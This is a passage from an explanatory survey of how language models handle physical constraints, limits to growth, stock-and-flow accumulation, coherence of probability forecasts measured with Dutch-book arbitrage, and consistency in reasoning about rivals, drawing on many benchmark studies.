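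Larger models do better on simple pictures. In Mak, Zhu and colleagues' *PhysicsMind* (2026), GPT-5 correctly answered 77.5% of questions on Newton's first law, 70.0% on balance points and about 76% on levers. Newton's first law, that an object keeps its velocity unless a force acts on it, is momentum conservation for a single object.

### Momentum in generated video

A video generator has to obey physical laws in every frame, even when the prompt doesn't mention them. *PhyGround* (Lin, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) tested eight video models on 250 prompts, each with a starting image and a description of what should happen, such as a ball rolling off a table and falling. People then rated each video from 1 (fully implausible) to 5 (fully plausible) on the laws that applied to it. After the researchers removed careless raters, 352 remained.

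The models' average ratings were lowest for momentum (2.67) and collisions (2.68). Gravity averaged 2.81, conservation of liquids 3.16, and reflections and shadows 3.24. Wan2.2-27B scored highest on momentum at 3.15, ahead of Google's Veo 3.1 at 2.94. Veo 3.1 was clearly the best at making liquid flow realistically, but had only a small lead at keeping liquid from appearing or disappearing without cause.

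These ratings can't show whether momentum was conserved exactly. Raters judged only whether objects moved in plausible directions after a collision, so a ball that bounced back a little too fast would probably pass. Some of the failures they caught were gross. In one video, a player was supposed to kick a ball against a fence, but there was no kick or bounce, and the raters gave it 1 for momentum. Gemini 3.1 Pro, as an automatic judge, gave the same video 5. The prompts also made the task easier by stating the outcome, so the models had to show the right result but not work it out.

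### Simulations and measurements

Language models can avoid drawing or calculating the physics themselves by setting up a simulation. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (2026) tested three models on 220 simulation requests each. Of the simulations that ran, 41% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's and 60% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's had at least one confirmed departure from the requested physics, most often a wrong coefficient or boundary condition. A simulator can conserve energy perfectly while solving the wrong problem. For example, if the user wants an insulated wall but the model specifies one held at a fixed temperature, heat leaks out even though every equation balances.

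Checking a model's work as it goes can help it respect physical constraints. In *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* (2026), one agent writes formulas for how materials respond to stress and another checks them. With Claude Opus as both agents, the formulas reached 95% adherence to the constraints in numerical tests.

Generated data can also obey a law too closely to be realistic. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) describes a language model that produced readings from an electrical circuit. Under Ohm's law, voltage equals current times resistance, but real instruments have some measurement error, and the experimental data deviated from the law by about 0.001 ohm. The generated data deviated by about 10⁻¹⁷ ohm, which suggests that the model calculated one reading from the other. The paper counts this as a violation of physical constraints. More accurately, the data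 obey the law but are a poor imitation of measurements.

### Operating limits in forecasts

Electricity grids have limits that constrain a forecast much as laws of nature do. The load (the power that users draw) may have to stay below a maximum or above a minimum. A ramp-rate limit restricts how fast the load may change from one moment to the next, and a variability limit restricts how much it may fluctuate overall. In *When LLM Meets Time Series*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The models received past data and one such limit to respect, then wrote and ran Python code, which they could revise after seeing the results.

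A forecast succeeded if it had the right length, kept to the limit and had an average error below 100%. The averages for the eight models were:

| Limit | One grid (%) | One grid, with weather data (%) | Several grids (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum load | 87 | 64 | 68 |
| Minimum load | 82 | 71 | 65 |
| Ramp rate | 74 | 63 | 70 |
| Variability | 71 | 49 | 46 |

Ye and colleagues examined GPT-4o's failures and found that it broke limits more often when it had to forecast several grids together. All eight models did worse on variability with several grids than with a single grid without weather data, but five did better on ramp rates. Some failures were crashed programs or poor forecasts rather than broken limits, and each score is based on few tasks.

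Some of these limits are easy to enforce in code. One line can replace every value above the maximum with the maximum. A limit on variability is harder to enforce because variability depends on all the values together, so correcting one value can't guarantee that the whole forecast complies.

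## Do models allow for the limits of growth?

In the electricity tests, each request included the limit that the forecast had to respect. Often nobody states the limit, and the forecaster has to realise that there is one. Suppose 10 people in a town of 1,000 have caught a new disease, nobody catches it twice, and the total doubles every three days. The total reaches 640 on day 18, and at that rate it would pass 1,000 on day 20. It can't, so growth has to slow before then, even if the town does nothing. But a forecaster can't tell this from the early figures of 10, 20, 40 and 80, which would be the same in a city of a million.

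### Stocks, flows and epidemics

A stock is a quantity that builds up or runs down, like the water in a bathtub, and its flows are the rates at which it fills and drains. If I is the inflow and O the outflow, the stock at time T is:

stock(T) = stock(0) + ∫₀ᵀ (I − O) dt

A stock rises whenever the inflow exceeds the outflow, even if the inflow is falling. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, give the example of the US national debt, which keeps rising while the deficit shrinks, because a smaller deficit still adds to it.

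The susceptible-infected-recovered (SIR) model divides a population into three stocks: people who can still catch the disease (S), people who have it (I), and people who have recovered and are immune (R). Each day, βSI/N people move from S to I, and γI people move from I to R. β is the number of people one infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible, and γ is the share of infected people who recover each day. People only move between stocks, so S + I + R always equals the population, N.

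The number infected therefore changes by (βS/N − γ)I each day. At first almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the number grows by a nearly constant percentage. With β = 0.39 and γ = 0.13, it grows by 26% a day and doubles every three days. Growth slows as S falls and stops when S/N = γ/β, which is one third here. In the town of 1,000, this happens once about 667 people have caught the disease.

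### Why a yes-or-no score can miss the error

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, tested how well 29 language models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, forecast quantities that grow quickly and may then turn. For most forecasts, a model gave five numbers describing a range of outcomes, from p10, the value the outcome should stay below 10% of the time, to p90, the value it should stay below 90% of the time.

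The researchers scored the ranges with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, y is the actual outcome, and 1[z ≥ y] is 1 if z ≥ y and 0 otherwise. For each z, the squared term is the Brier score for the question "Will the outcome be at most z?", so the CRPS adds up Brier scores over every possible threshold.

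Suppose two forecasters predict next month's cases, and the actual number turns out to be 100. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Stated chance of more than 200 cases | Brier score for that question | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of 100 cases, 50% of 300 | 50% | 0.25 | 50 |
| 60% chance of 100 cases, 40% of 3,000 | 40% | 0.16 | 464 |

The second forecast scores better on the yes-or-no question because 3,000 cases count the same as 201. But its CRPS is nine times worse, because it is penalized 0.16 at each of the 2,900 thresholds between 100 and 3,000. The CRPS has no upper limit, so one enormous overestimate can dominate a model's average.

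### More capable models, worse forecasts

Merrill and colleagues ranked the models by capability, using an index of standard benchmark scores, and by forecast quality. A negative correlation between the two rankings means that the more capable models tended to forecast worse.

| Series | How far ahead | Correlation of capability with CRPS quality |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | Up to 210 days | −0.62 |
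| Straight-line growth, then a drop | Up to 210 days | +0.61 |
| Simulated game worlds | Furthest of seven points | −0.42 |
| COVID-19 cases, 60 countries | Several horizons | −0.54 |
| House prices, 19 US urban areas | 36 months | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices, 12 hyperinflations | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 |
| US measles, 1928–1962 | 20 weeks | −0.41 |
| Recent US influenza | Pooled | +0.14 |

The game worlds came from Freeciv, an empire-building computer game, with AI players on every side. The researchers froze each game at some turn, gave the models a long report on it, and asked them to forecast each civilisation's treasury, territory, population, cities, technologies and score. The games were new, so no model could have seen the results in training. At the nearest forecast point, more capable models forecast better (+0.67). At the furthest point, more capable models forecast worse on all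 four quantities that often fall, though only the treasury result was statistically significant on its own. They still did better on technologies, which a civilisation can't lose, and on the overall score.

The best evidence about the cause comes from comparing the epidemics with the straight-line series. Both turn downwards, but only the epidemics accelerate first. On the epidemics, the more capable models recognised the exponential growth and extended it further. This hardly changed their lower estimates but raised their upper ones, so the top of the range was far too high after the turn. Merrill and colleagues did not test exponential growth that continues, where high upper estimates would presumably have helped.

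The real-world data show the same pattern, but the researchers chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because a turn had already happened, so these results can't show how often models fail this way in practice. A forecaster in 2005 could not have known that house prices were about to fall. The measles data are less selective, since they include all 1,339 usable pre-vaccine seasons, mild and severe. Each model saw 12 weeks of rising cases. More capable models forecast better two weeks ahead (+0.64), no better at eight weeks, and worse from 12 weeks on.

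The measles result has two weaknesses. First, most of the forecasts were too low. Sixteen weeks ahead, cases should have stayed below p90 in 90% of seasons, but on average across models they did so in only 21%. The more capable models made this mistake less often, but they scored worse overall because some of their overestimates were huge. Second, the correlation depends a good deal on three Mistral models near the bottom of the capability ranking, whose average CRPS was only about 400 cases, compared with more than 100,000 for o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and a Grok 4.1 model. Without the Mistral models, the correlation at 16 weeks weakens from −0.40 to −0.20, which could be due to chance.

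The choice of score reversed the result. When Merrill and colleagues took the four quantities that often fall and turned their game forecasts into yes-or-no answers, the correlation between capability and forecast quality was +0.50, compared with −0.51 under CRPS. For the measles forecasts, the correlation was positive at all nine thresholds they tried. Most tests of language-model forecasting use yes-or-no questions, so they would miss the problem. Someone who only needs to know whether a hospital will fill up can use the more capable model's better yes-or-no forecast, but someone deciding how many beds to build needs a good forecast of the whole range of outcomes.

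### Size and training in one family

Capable models differ from weaker ones in many ways, so Merrill and colleagues also compared four versions of Llama 3.1. They tested a base model and an assistant model at each of two sizes, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. A base model only continues text, and further training turns it into an assistant. Each version continued 100 epidemic series written as plain lists of numbers. The table gives the average CRPS 210 days ahead, excluding the most extreme tenth of the series at each end.

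| Model | Base | After assistant training |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 3,100 | 1.1 million |
| 405 billion parameters | 67,000 | 36 million billion |

No simulated population was larger than a million people. Larger model size and assistant training each made the forecasts worse, and together they made them worse still. In the smaller model, assistant training barely changed the error on the median series but raised the error at least tenfold on 41% of series. In the larger model, it did so on 63% of series, and the median error rose about 34-fold. On straight-line series without a crash, all four versions had average errors of about 6 or 7.

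### Naming the subject

In most of these tests the models received only numbers, with no indication that they were counts of people. Nobody could apply a population limit without knowing that, so some overestimation is understandable. Telling the models that the trend "may or may not continue" did not help on COVID-19 or hyperinflation, though it helped somewhat on house prices.

Naming the subject had mixed effects. Giving the models the country and start date raised the COVID-19 correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. They may have judged epidemics better, or they may have remembered what happened in those countries. Naming the city removed the problem for house prices. For measles, one sentence saying that the series tracked a communicable disease raised the correlation at 20 weeks ahead from −0.50 to −0.08, but did much less at 12 weeks.

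Naming the country and period made no difference to the hyperinflation forecasts, although the models could identify the crisis. When the researchers asked four models what was happening in each economy at the time, the models identified it in 46 of 48 answers. While forecasting Brazilian prices from the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 even wrote that a currency reform might stabilise them. It then continued "But following the trend..." and gave middle estimates about seven million times too high. Again, a model stated a rule without using it, although here the rule was only a likelihood.

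### What the epidemic test measures

Merrill and colleagues attribute the turn in their simulated epidemics to a public-health measure that cut transmission by 30 to 70%, starting between day 70 and day 149. No forecaster could deduce the date of such a measure from the first 60 days. However, the published settings imply that new infections often peaked before the measure began, because susceptible people were running short. With every setting in the middle of its range (500,000 people, each case initially infecting 2.75 others), this peak comes on about day 66. The fastest epidemics would peak before day 60, within the history the models saw, unless the researchers left those out. The models were not given the population size, so the test measures whether they judge that growth may end, not whether they can apply a stated law.

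Nearly every reasoning model in the epidemic and real-world tests also ran at its lowest reasoning setting, but this matters less than might be expected. When Merrill and colleagues reran Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 with extended reasoning on 300 measles series, their scores at 16 and 20 weeks hardly changed. In the game worlds, the 11 models that reasoned by default showed a stronger reversal than the whole group (−0.56 against −0.42), though with so few models the difference could be due to chance. A test that states the population and lets the models run a simulation would more fairly measure whether they respect the limit.

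### How people handle accumulation

People make basic mistakes with stocks and flows even when they have all the information. In *Bathtub Dynamics*, Booth Sweeney and Sterman (2000) showed students at MIT's business school a graph of water entering and leaving a tub and asked them to draw the amount in the tub over time. The tub starts with 100 litres and drains at 50 litres a second. The inflow starts at 75 litres a second and alternates between 75 and 25 every four seconds, so the level rises steadily to 200 litres, falls back to 100 and repeats.

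The average score was 77%, and a fifth of the students failed to show the water rising when more flowed in than out and falling when less did. When the inflow rose and fell steadily, the average dropped to 48%. One student with a PhD in physics wrote the correct equations but drew a curve unrelated to them.

A third problem added a delay. A factory's weekly orders rise from 10,000 to 11,000, but production takes four weeks to respond, so the factory loses 4,000 items from its inventory. To rebuild it, production must exceed orders until the factory has made 4,000 extra items. In 89% of the students' drawings, production made up an amount other than the 4,000 items lost.

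Cronin and colleagues gave 173 graduate students a graph of people entering and leaving a shop each minute. Almost all could read off when the most people entered, but only 44% could tell when the most people were inside, which is when the two lines cross. Another 29% chose the minute when arrivals exceeded departures by the most. Further experiments ruled out several easy explanations for these errors. Performance did not improve significantly with a simpler graph, a table instead of a graph, a bathtub instead of a shop, or the chance to leave early. In the last experiment, students drew the number of people inside, and 71% of the wrong drawings copied the shape of the inflow or the net flow.

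Predicting a stock by copying the shape of its flow works for exponential growth, where the two have the same shape, but fails once growth is no longer exponential.

### Similar tests of language models

*Performance of Large Language Models in Graduate-Level System Dynamics Exams*, by Çetiner, Yücel and Barlas, is the closest equivalent for language models. They gave ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek, all in their deep-thinking modes, a midterm and a final exam that 28 graduate students had taken. ChatGPT and Gemini beat the class average on both. But on the midterm question about drawing a stock's curve from its flows, and the reverse, ChatGPT scored 80%, Gemini 60% and DeepSeek 13%, against a class average of 91%. The models lost marks mostly for describing the curve in words instead of drawing it, and most of their descriptions were reasonable, so the low scores are weak evidence that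 they misunderstand accumulation.

Managing a stock over time may be harder than describing one. In the beer game, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each order stock that arrives after a delay. A retailer who is 40 crates short may order 40, still be short the next week, order 40 more, and then receive 80. The retailer has failed to count the supply line, which is the stock already ordered but not yet delivered. This mistake makes orders swing more widely at each stage from the retailer to the factory.

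According to *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026), which reviews earlier experiments, language-model agents also fail to account fully for the supply line, and letting them negotiate with one another can reduce the swings. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), agents' decisions also varied between runs, even with the same demand and supply-chain state.

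## Do a model's probabilities fit together?

If a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the next US presidential election, at least one of the numbers is wrong, and this is clear before the election. Probabilities constrain one another much as stocks and flows do. Forecasts are coherent if they could all come from one probability distribution.

### De Finetti's theorem

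Suppose the model had to trade at its own probabilities. A contract that pays $1 if the Democrats win would cost $0.60, and so would the Republican one. Someone who sold the model one of each would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1, keeping at least $0.20 whoever wins. A set of bets that makes money in every outcome is called a Dutch book. In the 1930s the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a Dutch book exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent.

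In symbols, let p₁ to pₙ be the stated probabilities of the events E₁ to Eₙ. A bettor stakes bᵢ on event i, with a negative stake for a bet against it. Let 1[ω ∈ Eᵢ] equal 1 if event i happens in outcome ω, and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor's profit in outcome ω is:

profit(ω) = Σᵢ bᵢ (1[ω ∈ Eᵢ] − pᵢ)

According to the theorem, these two statements are either both true or both false:

- No choice of stakes makes the profit positive in every outcome.
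- Some probability distribution P gives P(Eᵢ) = pᵢ for every event.

One direction of the theorem is easy to prove. If the probabilities come from one distribution, every bet has an average profit of zero under it, and so does any combination of bets. A profit that averages zero can't be positive in every outcome. The other direction matters more for testing models, as Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality*. It implies that a model whose answers allow no Dutch book can't fail any further test of coherence on the same answers.

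### Measuring the guaranteed profit

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the theorem to measure how incoherent a set of forecasts is. They list every outcome that the events can tell apart and set Mᵢⱼ to 1 if event i happens in outcome j, and to 0 otherwise. The arbitrage profit is then:

max over b with Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1 of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ]

The inner minimum is the bettor's profit in the worst outcome, and the outer maximum is taken over the stakes, to make that profit as large as possible. Without the cap on total stakes, a bettor with a Dutch book could increase the guaranteed profit without limit by scaling up the bets. The problem is a linear program, which maximises a linear quantity under linear limits, so standard software can solve it exactly.

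The same number also measures a distance:

min over coherent forecasts q of [ max over i of |qᵢ − pᵢ| ]

The bettor's largest guaranteed profit equals the smallest adjustment that would make the forecasts coherent, measured by the probability that has to move furthest. The proof first replaces the worst single outcome with the worst mixture of outcomes, which leaves the guaranteed profit unchanged because an average is never lower than its lowest value. Each mixture is a probability distribution, so it gives a coherent forecast q, and the bettor's average profit under it is Σᵢ bᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ). By the minimax theorem, the guaranteed profit is the same if q is chosen first, to minimize the bettor's profit, and the bettor then responds. The bettor's best response is to put the whole stake on the event with the widest gap between qᵢ and pᵢ, which earns exactly that gap. The profit is therefore zero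 only if p is itself coherent, which proves the harder half of de Finetti's theorem.

Andrews and Sarkar give an example from an unusually incoherent set of answers. The model had to forecast z, a stock's return on the next day divided by the standard deviation of its returns over the previous 60 days.

| Range of z | Stated probability | Bettor's position |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0.4000 | Buys one third of a contract |
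| 0 to 1 | 0.3833 | Buys one third of a contract |
| −1 to 1 | 0.8167 | Sells one third of a contract |

The first two ranges make up the third, so their probabilities should sum to 0.8167, but they sum to 0.7833. The bettor pays 0.2611 for the two narrow contracts and receives 0.2722 for the wide one. If z lands between −1 and 1, the bettor wins one third on a narrow contract and owes one third on the wide one. Otherwise, no contract pays. The bettor keeps about 0.011 per unit staked in both cases. The distance is also about 0.011, because the smallest change that closes the gap of 0.0334 moves each of the three probabilities by a third of it.

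### Fifteen models on stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar drew 100 stock-days, each a particular stock on a particular date, from the second half of 2025. For each stock-day, they gave a model the previous 60 daily returns but not the company's name. Four ranges of z (below −1, −1 to 0, 0 to 1, and above 1) can combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain ones. They asked each question in a separate session, as if from a different user, and ran the models at their providers' default reasoning settings.

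The most coherent of the 15 models was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, with an average arbitrage profit of 0.0021. The profit was at least 0.1% of the stake on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 1% on six. Rounding the answers to four decimal places could create a profit of at most 0.00005, so it can't explain this. None of the much newer models in the comparison, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did better. Mistral Small 3.2 did worst, with an average of 0.199, nearly a hundred times as much. To make its 14 probabilities coherent, at least one would have had to move by about 20 percentage points on average.

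Accuracy varied far less than coherence, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two rankings largely agreed (a rank correlation of 0.91). The narrow range partly reflects the task. If returns followed a bell curve with the stated standard deviation, a forecaster who knew the curve exactly would still score about 0.205, so good models could score only slightly better than the others. Some of the newer models may have seen the actual returns in training, which could improve their accuracy scores but would not make their coherence scores misleading, since a model that answered from memorised outcomes would be coherent.

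The measure doesn't require knowing outcomes, so it also works for distant events. When the researchers asked GPT-OSS-120B about single trading days two, five and ten years ahead, the average profit was 0.007 to 0.008, three to four times higher than for the next day.

### Linked questions and stray remarks

Andrews and Sarkar ran the rest of their experiments on GPT-OSS-120B alone. Questions that link two stocks or two days made its answers less coherent. Part of this is automatic, because a bettor can ignore extra events, so adding events to a set can raise the arbitrage profit but never lower it. The researchers therefore also compared linked and scattered sets of eight questions each. A linked set might include the chance that stock A falls sharply, and the four chances that it does so while stock B lands in each of its four ranges. Those four must sum to the first. A scattered set also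 had four questions about both stocks, but they concerned different ranges of A, so no such sum applied. The average profit was higher for linked sets by 0.001 with two stocks and by 0.002 with two days. These differences are small, but the second is as large as the model's average profit on the basic questions.

Irrelevant remarks had a bigger effect. The researchers added a note from the person asking, such as that they had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70%. Most of the seven notes reliably raised incoherence, about tenfold in the worst cases. The most harmful were a statement of optimism about the stock and an admitted amateur's gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. One likely reason is that a note pushes the answer to every question in the same direction. If a model leans towards 70% both when asked whether a stock will rise and when asked whether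 it won't, the two probabilities sum to more than 1.

Useful information didn't always make the model more coherent. Giving it the share of past returns in each range did, but telling it to work out those shares itself made it much less coherent, presumably because it had to count again in each session. Adding the company's name made it slightly less coherent, and adding a news headline made it much less coherent.

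Giving GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions in a single query removed nearly all of the incoherence, leaving about as much as rounding would produce. The model could therefore make its probabilities fit together when it answered the questions together. Averaging five answers to each question helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were identical every time. The errors came from answering each question without the others in view, as happens when people ask a chatbot one question at a time.

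### Ten checks on forecasts of real events

Researchers had already scored language models by the bets they would lose as forecasters. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, on questions from prediction markets and news articles. GPT-4o used each question, or a pair of related ones, to write a small group of questions whose answers should satisfy a rule of probability. The forecaster then answered each question in the group separately. The table below lists six of the ten rules and the share of prediction-market groups on which o1-mini, a reasoning model, failed. The last two columns give the correlation across forecasters between violations of the rule and the Brier score.

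| Check | Rule | o1-mini failed (%) | Correlation, market questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Same question reworded, same answer | 56 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 27 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And/or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 65 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
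| Evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) P(B) + P(A given not B) P(not B) | 47 | 0.20 | −0.11 |

These figures use an arbitrage measure that differs from Andrews and Sarkar's. The bettor trades with a market maker whose price moves as the bettor buys. Moving the price of a contract from p to p′ earns log p′ − log p if the event happens, and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't. For an event with stated probability a, whose opposite has stated probability b, the guaranteed profit works out as:

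V = −2 log( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) )

The logarithmic measure gives about 0.010 for probabilities of 50% and 60%, and the researchers counted any group at or above 0.01 as a failure. It gives 0.057 for 89% and 1%, whose sum is also ten points from 100%. Andrews and Sarkar's measure gives 0.05 for both pairs. The logarithmic measure gives larger values for errors near 0 and 1, which makes sense if a disagreement between 1% and 11% matters more than one between 40% and 50%.

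Paleka and colleagues also used a frequentist measure, which allows for noise. Imagine a forecaster who simulates the future 400 times and reports how often each event happened. That forecaster's numbers wouldn't fit together perfectly either. For negation, the measure divides the gap by roughly the size that chance would produce:

v = |a + b − 1| / √( a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001 )

A pair fails if v exceeds 0.129, as about 1% of the simulating forecaster's pairs would. A pair of 50% and 59% just passes.

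More coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate. Averaged over all ten checks, the frequentist measure had a correlation with the Brier score of 0.85 on market questions and 0.66 on news questions, and the arbitrage measure had correlations of 0.62 and 0.49. Coherence predicted accuracy somewhat better than errors on a general knowledge test did (correlations of 0.55 and 0.38). But Paleka and colleagues tested few forecasters, and they acknowledge that the link exists partly because better models are both more coherent and more accurate. The results also varied widely between checks. On news questions, forecasters that were more coherent on negation were slightly less accurate.

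### What repairing the forecasts achieved

If incoherence is associated with inaccuracy, removing it might make forecasts better. Paleka and colleagues built a program, ArbitrageForecaster, to test this. It takes a question, writes related questions, gets the model's forecast for each, and replaces the forecasts with the coherent prices that the bettor would move the market to. For a question and its paraphrase, this means averaging the two forecasts in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), so that 70% and 40% become 55.5%. For a question and its negation, the program first subtracts the negation's forecast from 100%.

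Even so, the results aren't automatically coherent. Suppose a model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase of it, and 70% to a paraphrase of that paraphrase. The program repairs the first forecast with the second and the second with the third, and gets about 55% and 65%, which still disagree. Repeating the process brings them closer. The number of model calls multiplies with each round, though, so using all ten checks for four rounds would have cost about $2,500 per question even with the cheap GPT-4o mini. The researchers therefore tried only three of the checks. These are Paleka and colleagues' results for GPT-4o mini on news questions, after four rounds:

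| Check used for the repair | Negation groups failed (%) | Conditional groups failed (%) | Average violation, ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 88 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 9 | 96 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 44 | 95 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 6 | 98 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Evidence | 53 | 87 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Repairing negation nearly eliminated negation errors but made the forecasts less coherent overall and less accurate. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the repairs did not reliably improve accuracy or results on checks other than the ones used. The evidence check looks better than their conclusion suggests, because it lowered both the average violation on all ten checks and the Brier score. But the accuracy improvement is small, and the paper reports no margin of error for it.

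Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, extends a 2009 result by Joel Predd and colleagues to show that moving incoherent forecasts to the nearest coherent ones, in straight-line distance, always lowers their total squared error by at least the square of the distance moved, whatever the outcomes. ArbitrageForecaster has a similar guarantee for the logarithmic score. These results need not conflict with either guarantee, because both apply to the total across all the linked questions, while the Brier scores in the table cover only the original ones. If GPT-4o mini was worse at forecasting negated questions, which seems likely, then averaging the two forecasts would have improved the negated forecasts and worsened the original ones.

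The guaranteed gain is also tiny when the probabilities are only slightly incoherent. In the stock example, repairing the three probabilities improves their average Brier score by at least 0.0001, while the best and worst of the 15 models differed by about 0.02.

Larger gains have to come from information beyond the probabilities themselves. Yuan and colleagues trained a model that improved GPT-5.1's Brier score by 9.3%. A version that was given the forecasts but not the reasoning behind them improved it by only 2.7%, about the same as moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set. Averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 on each question, without using the links between questions, improved the score by 6.6% and removed around half of the inconsistency.

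### Coherent and wrong

A sceptic could object that coherence is cheap. A forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow is perfectly coherent, as Andrews and Sarkar acknowledge, and no bettor can make a Dutch book against someone whose beliefs all describe one possible world. The objection is correct, and the stock questions show how much it matters. Suppose that returns follow the bell curve, and compare three forecasters on the 14 events:

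| Forecaster | Arbitrage profit | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the curve exactly | 0 | 0.205 |
| Is certain that z will be between 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.376 |
| Answers 50% to every question | 0.25 | 0.250 |

The dogmatic forecaster has about a 34% chance of being right. When the forecast is wrong, eight of the 14 answers are completely wrong, yet the arbitrage profit stays at zero.

The forecaster who always answers 50% would pass Paleka and colleagues' negation, paraphrase and evidence checks. It does badly here only because the full set of events includes four separate ranges whose probabilities would sum to 2. A wide set of linked questions therefore catches empty answers that a few simple checks miss, but no set of questions can catch a consistent dogmatist. (Mistral Small 3.2, at 0.199, was not much more coherent than the forecaster who always answers 50%.)

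The dogmatist's trick can't explain the ranking of the 15 models, because their Brier scores were all far better than 0.376. But it did turn up in Dragonevskiy's tests of small open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, where near-zero incoherence at 7 billion coincided with near-total confidence on most questions. Some of that apparent coherence came from extreme answers rather than good judgement. This is a particular danger if developers use coherence as a training signal, since extreme confidence is an easy way to achieve it. Andrews argues more broadly that coherence is not sufficient for good behaviour and that other tests remain essential.

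### Newer models and hidden causes

In forecasting studies, nobody knows the true probability of an event, only whether it happened. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, avoids this by inventing the situations, so that every question has an exact answer. In one example, three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and their track records hint at which of them are careful. The model has to give the chance of closure. In separate calls, it also gives the chance that one source is careful and the chance of closure if that source is careful or careless. The pieces should combine into the first answer, by the same rule as Paleka and colleagues' evidence check:

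0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash measured the gap between the direct answer and the combined answer in log-odds. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The error column below gives the distance between the direct answer and the true probability, also in log-odds.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Average gap | Average error | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
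| GPT-6.1 Sol | Medium | 0.08 | 0.34 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 0.12 | 0.38 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | High | 0.15 | 0.37 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | Low | 0.21 | 0.47 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Medium | 0.26 | 0.73 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | High | 0.26 | 0.41 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Medium | 0.37 | 0.50 | 1,100 |

The two most coherent models were off by less than two percentage points on average. When the invented records stated every number and involved a single claim, all seven models were nearly exact. When the records used words such as "usually" and the question combined several claims, the average gap grew to 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but only 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

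Longer reasoning was not associated with better coherence, unlike in scheduling. The two most coherent models reasoned the least. When Potash asked the same question in three wordings, a model's answers were no more coherent for the wordings that made it reason longer. But all seven models reasoned for at least a few hundred tokens, so the test can't show whether they would do as well without reasoning.

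Asking in three wordings also distinguished unstable answers from persistent contradictions. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would remove much of the gap. Gemini's gaps tended to persist across wordings, so asking again would not help.

Every model's direct answers were less accurate when the gap was wide, with errors 2.2 to 4.8 times as large on questions with gaps above 0.5 as on questions with gaps of 0.1 or less. Some of this is bound to happen, since two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. But a user who doesn't know the truth could still use the gap to spot likely errors, by asking the model for the pieces as well as the whole. The user couldn't tell from the gap alone which answer to keep. When the gap was wide, the combined answer was closer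 to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash but only 28% of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5.

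## Do models reason consistently about rivals?

One chatbot's forecast doesn't affect a stock's return tomorrow, but rivals have expectations and plans of their own. Suppose a café owner plans to cut prices by 10% and expects to win a fifth of the customers of the café across the road. This forecast assumes that the other owner won't respond. If the other café can cut its prices just as easily, both cafés will more likely keep about the same customers and take in less money.

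Competitive symmetry puts three constraints on forecasts and plans about rivals. First, the rivals' chances or shares must add up to a fixed total, like the wins in the four-team league. If one firm gains five points of market share, the others together lose five.

Second, swapping the rivals' names must swap the answer. If a model gives A a 70% chance of beating B and draws are impossible, it must give B a 30% chance of beating A. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (2026) states the general rule as f(τ(x)) = τ(f(x)), where x is the problem, f produces the answer and τ changes the order of the players or moves. Reordering the problem and then solving it should give the same result as solving it and then reordering the answer.

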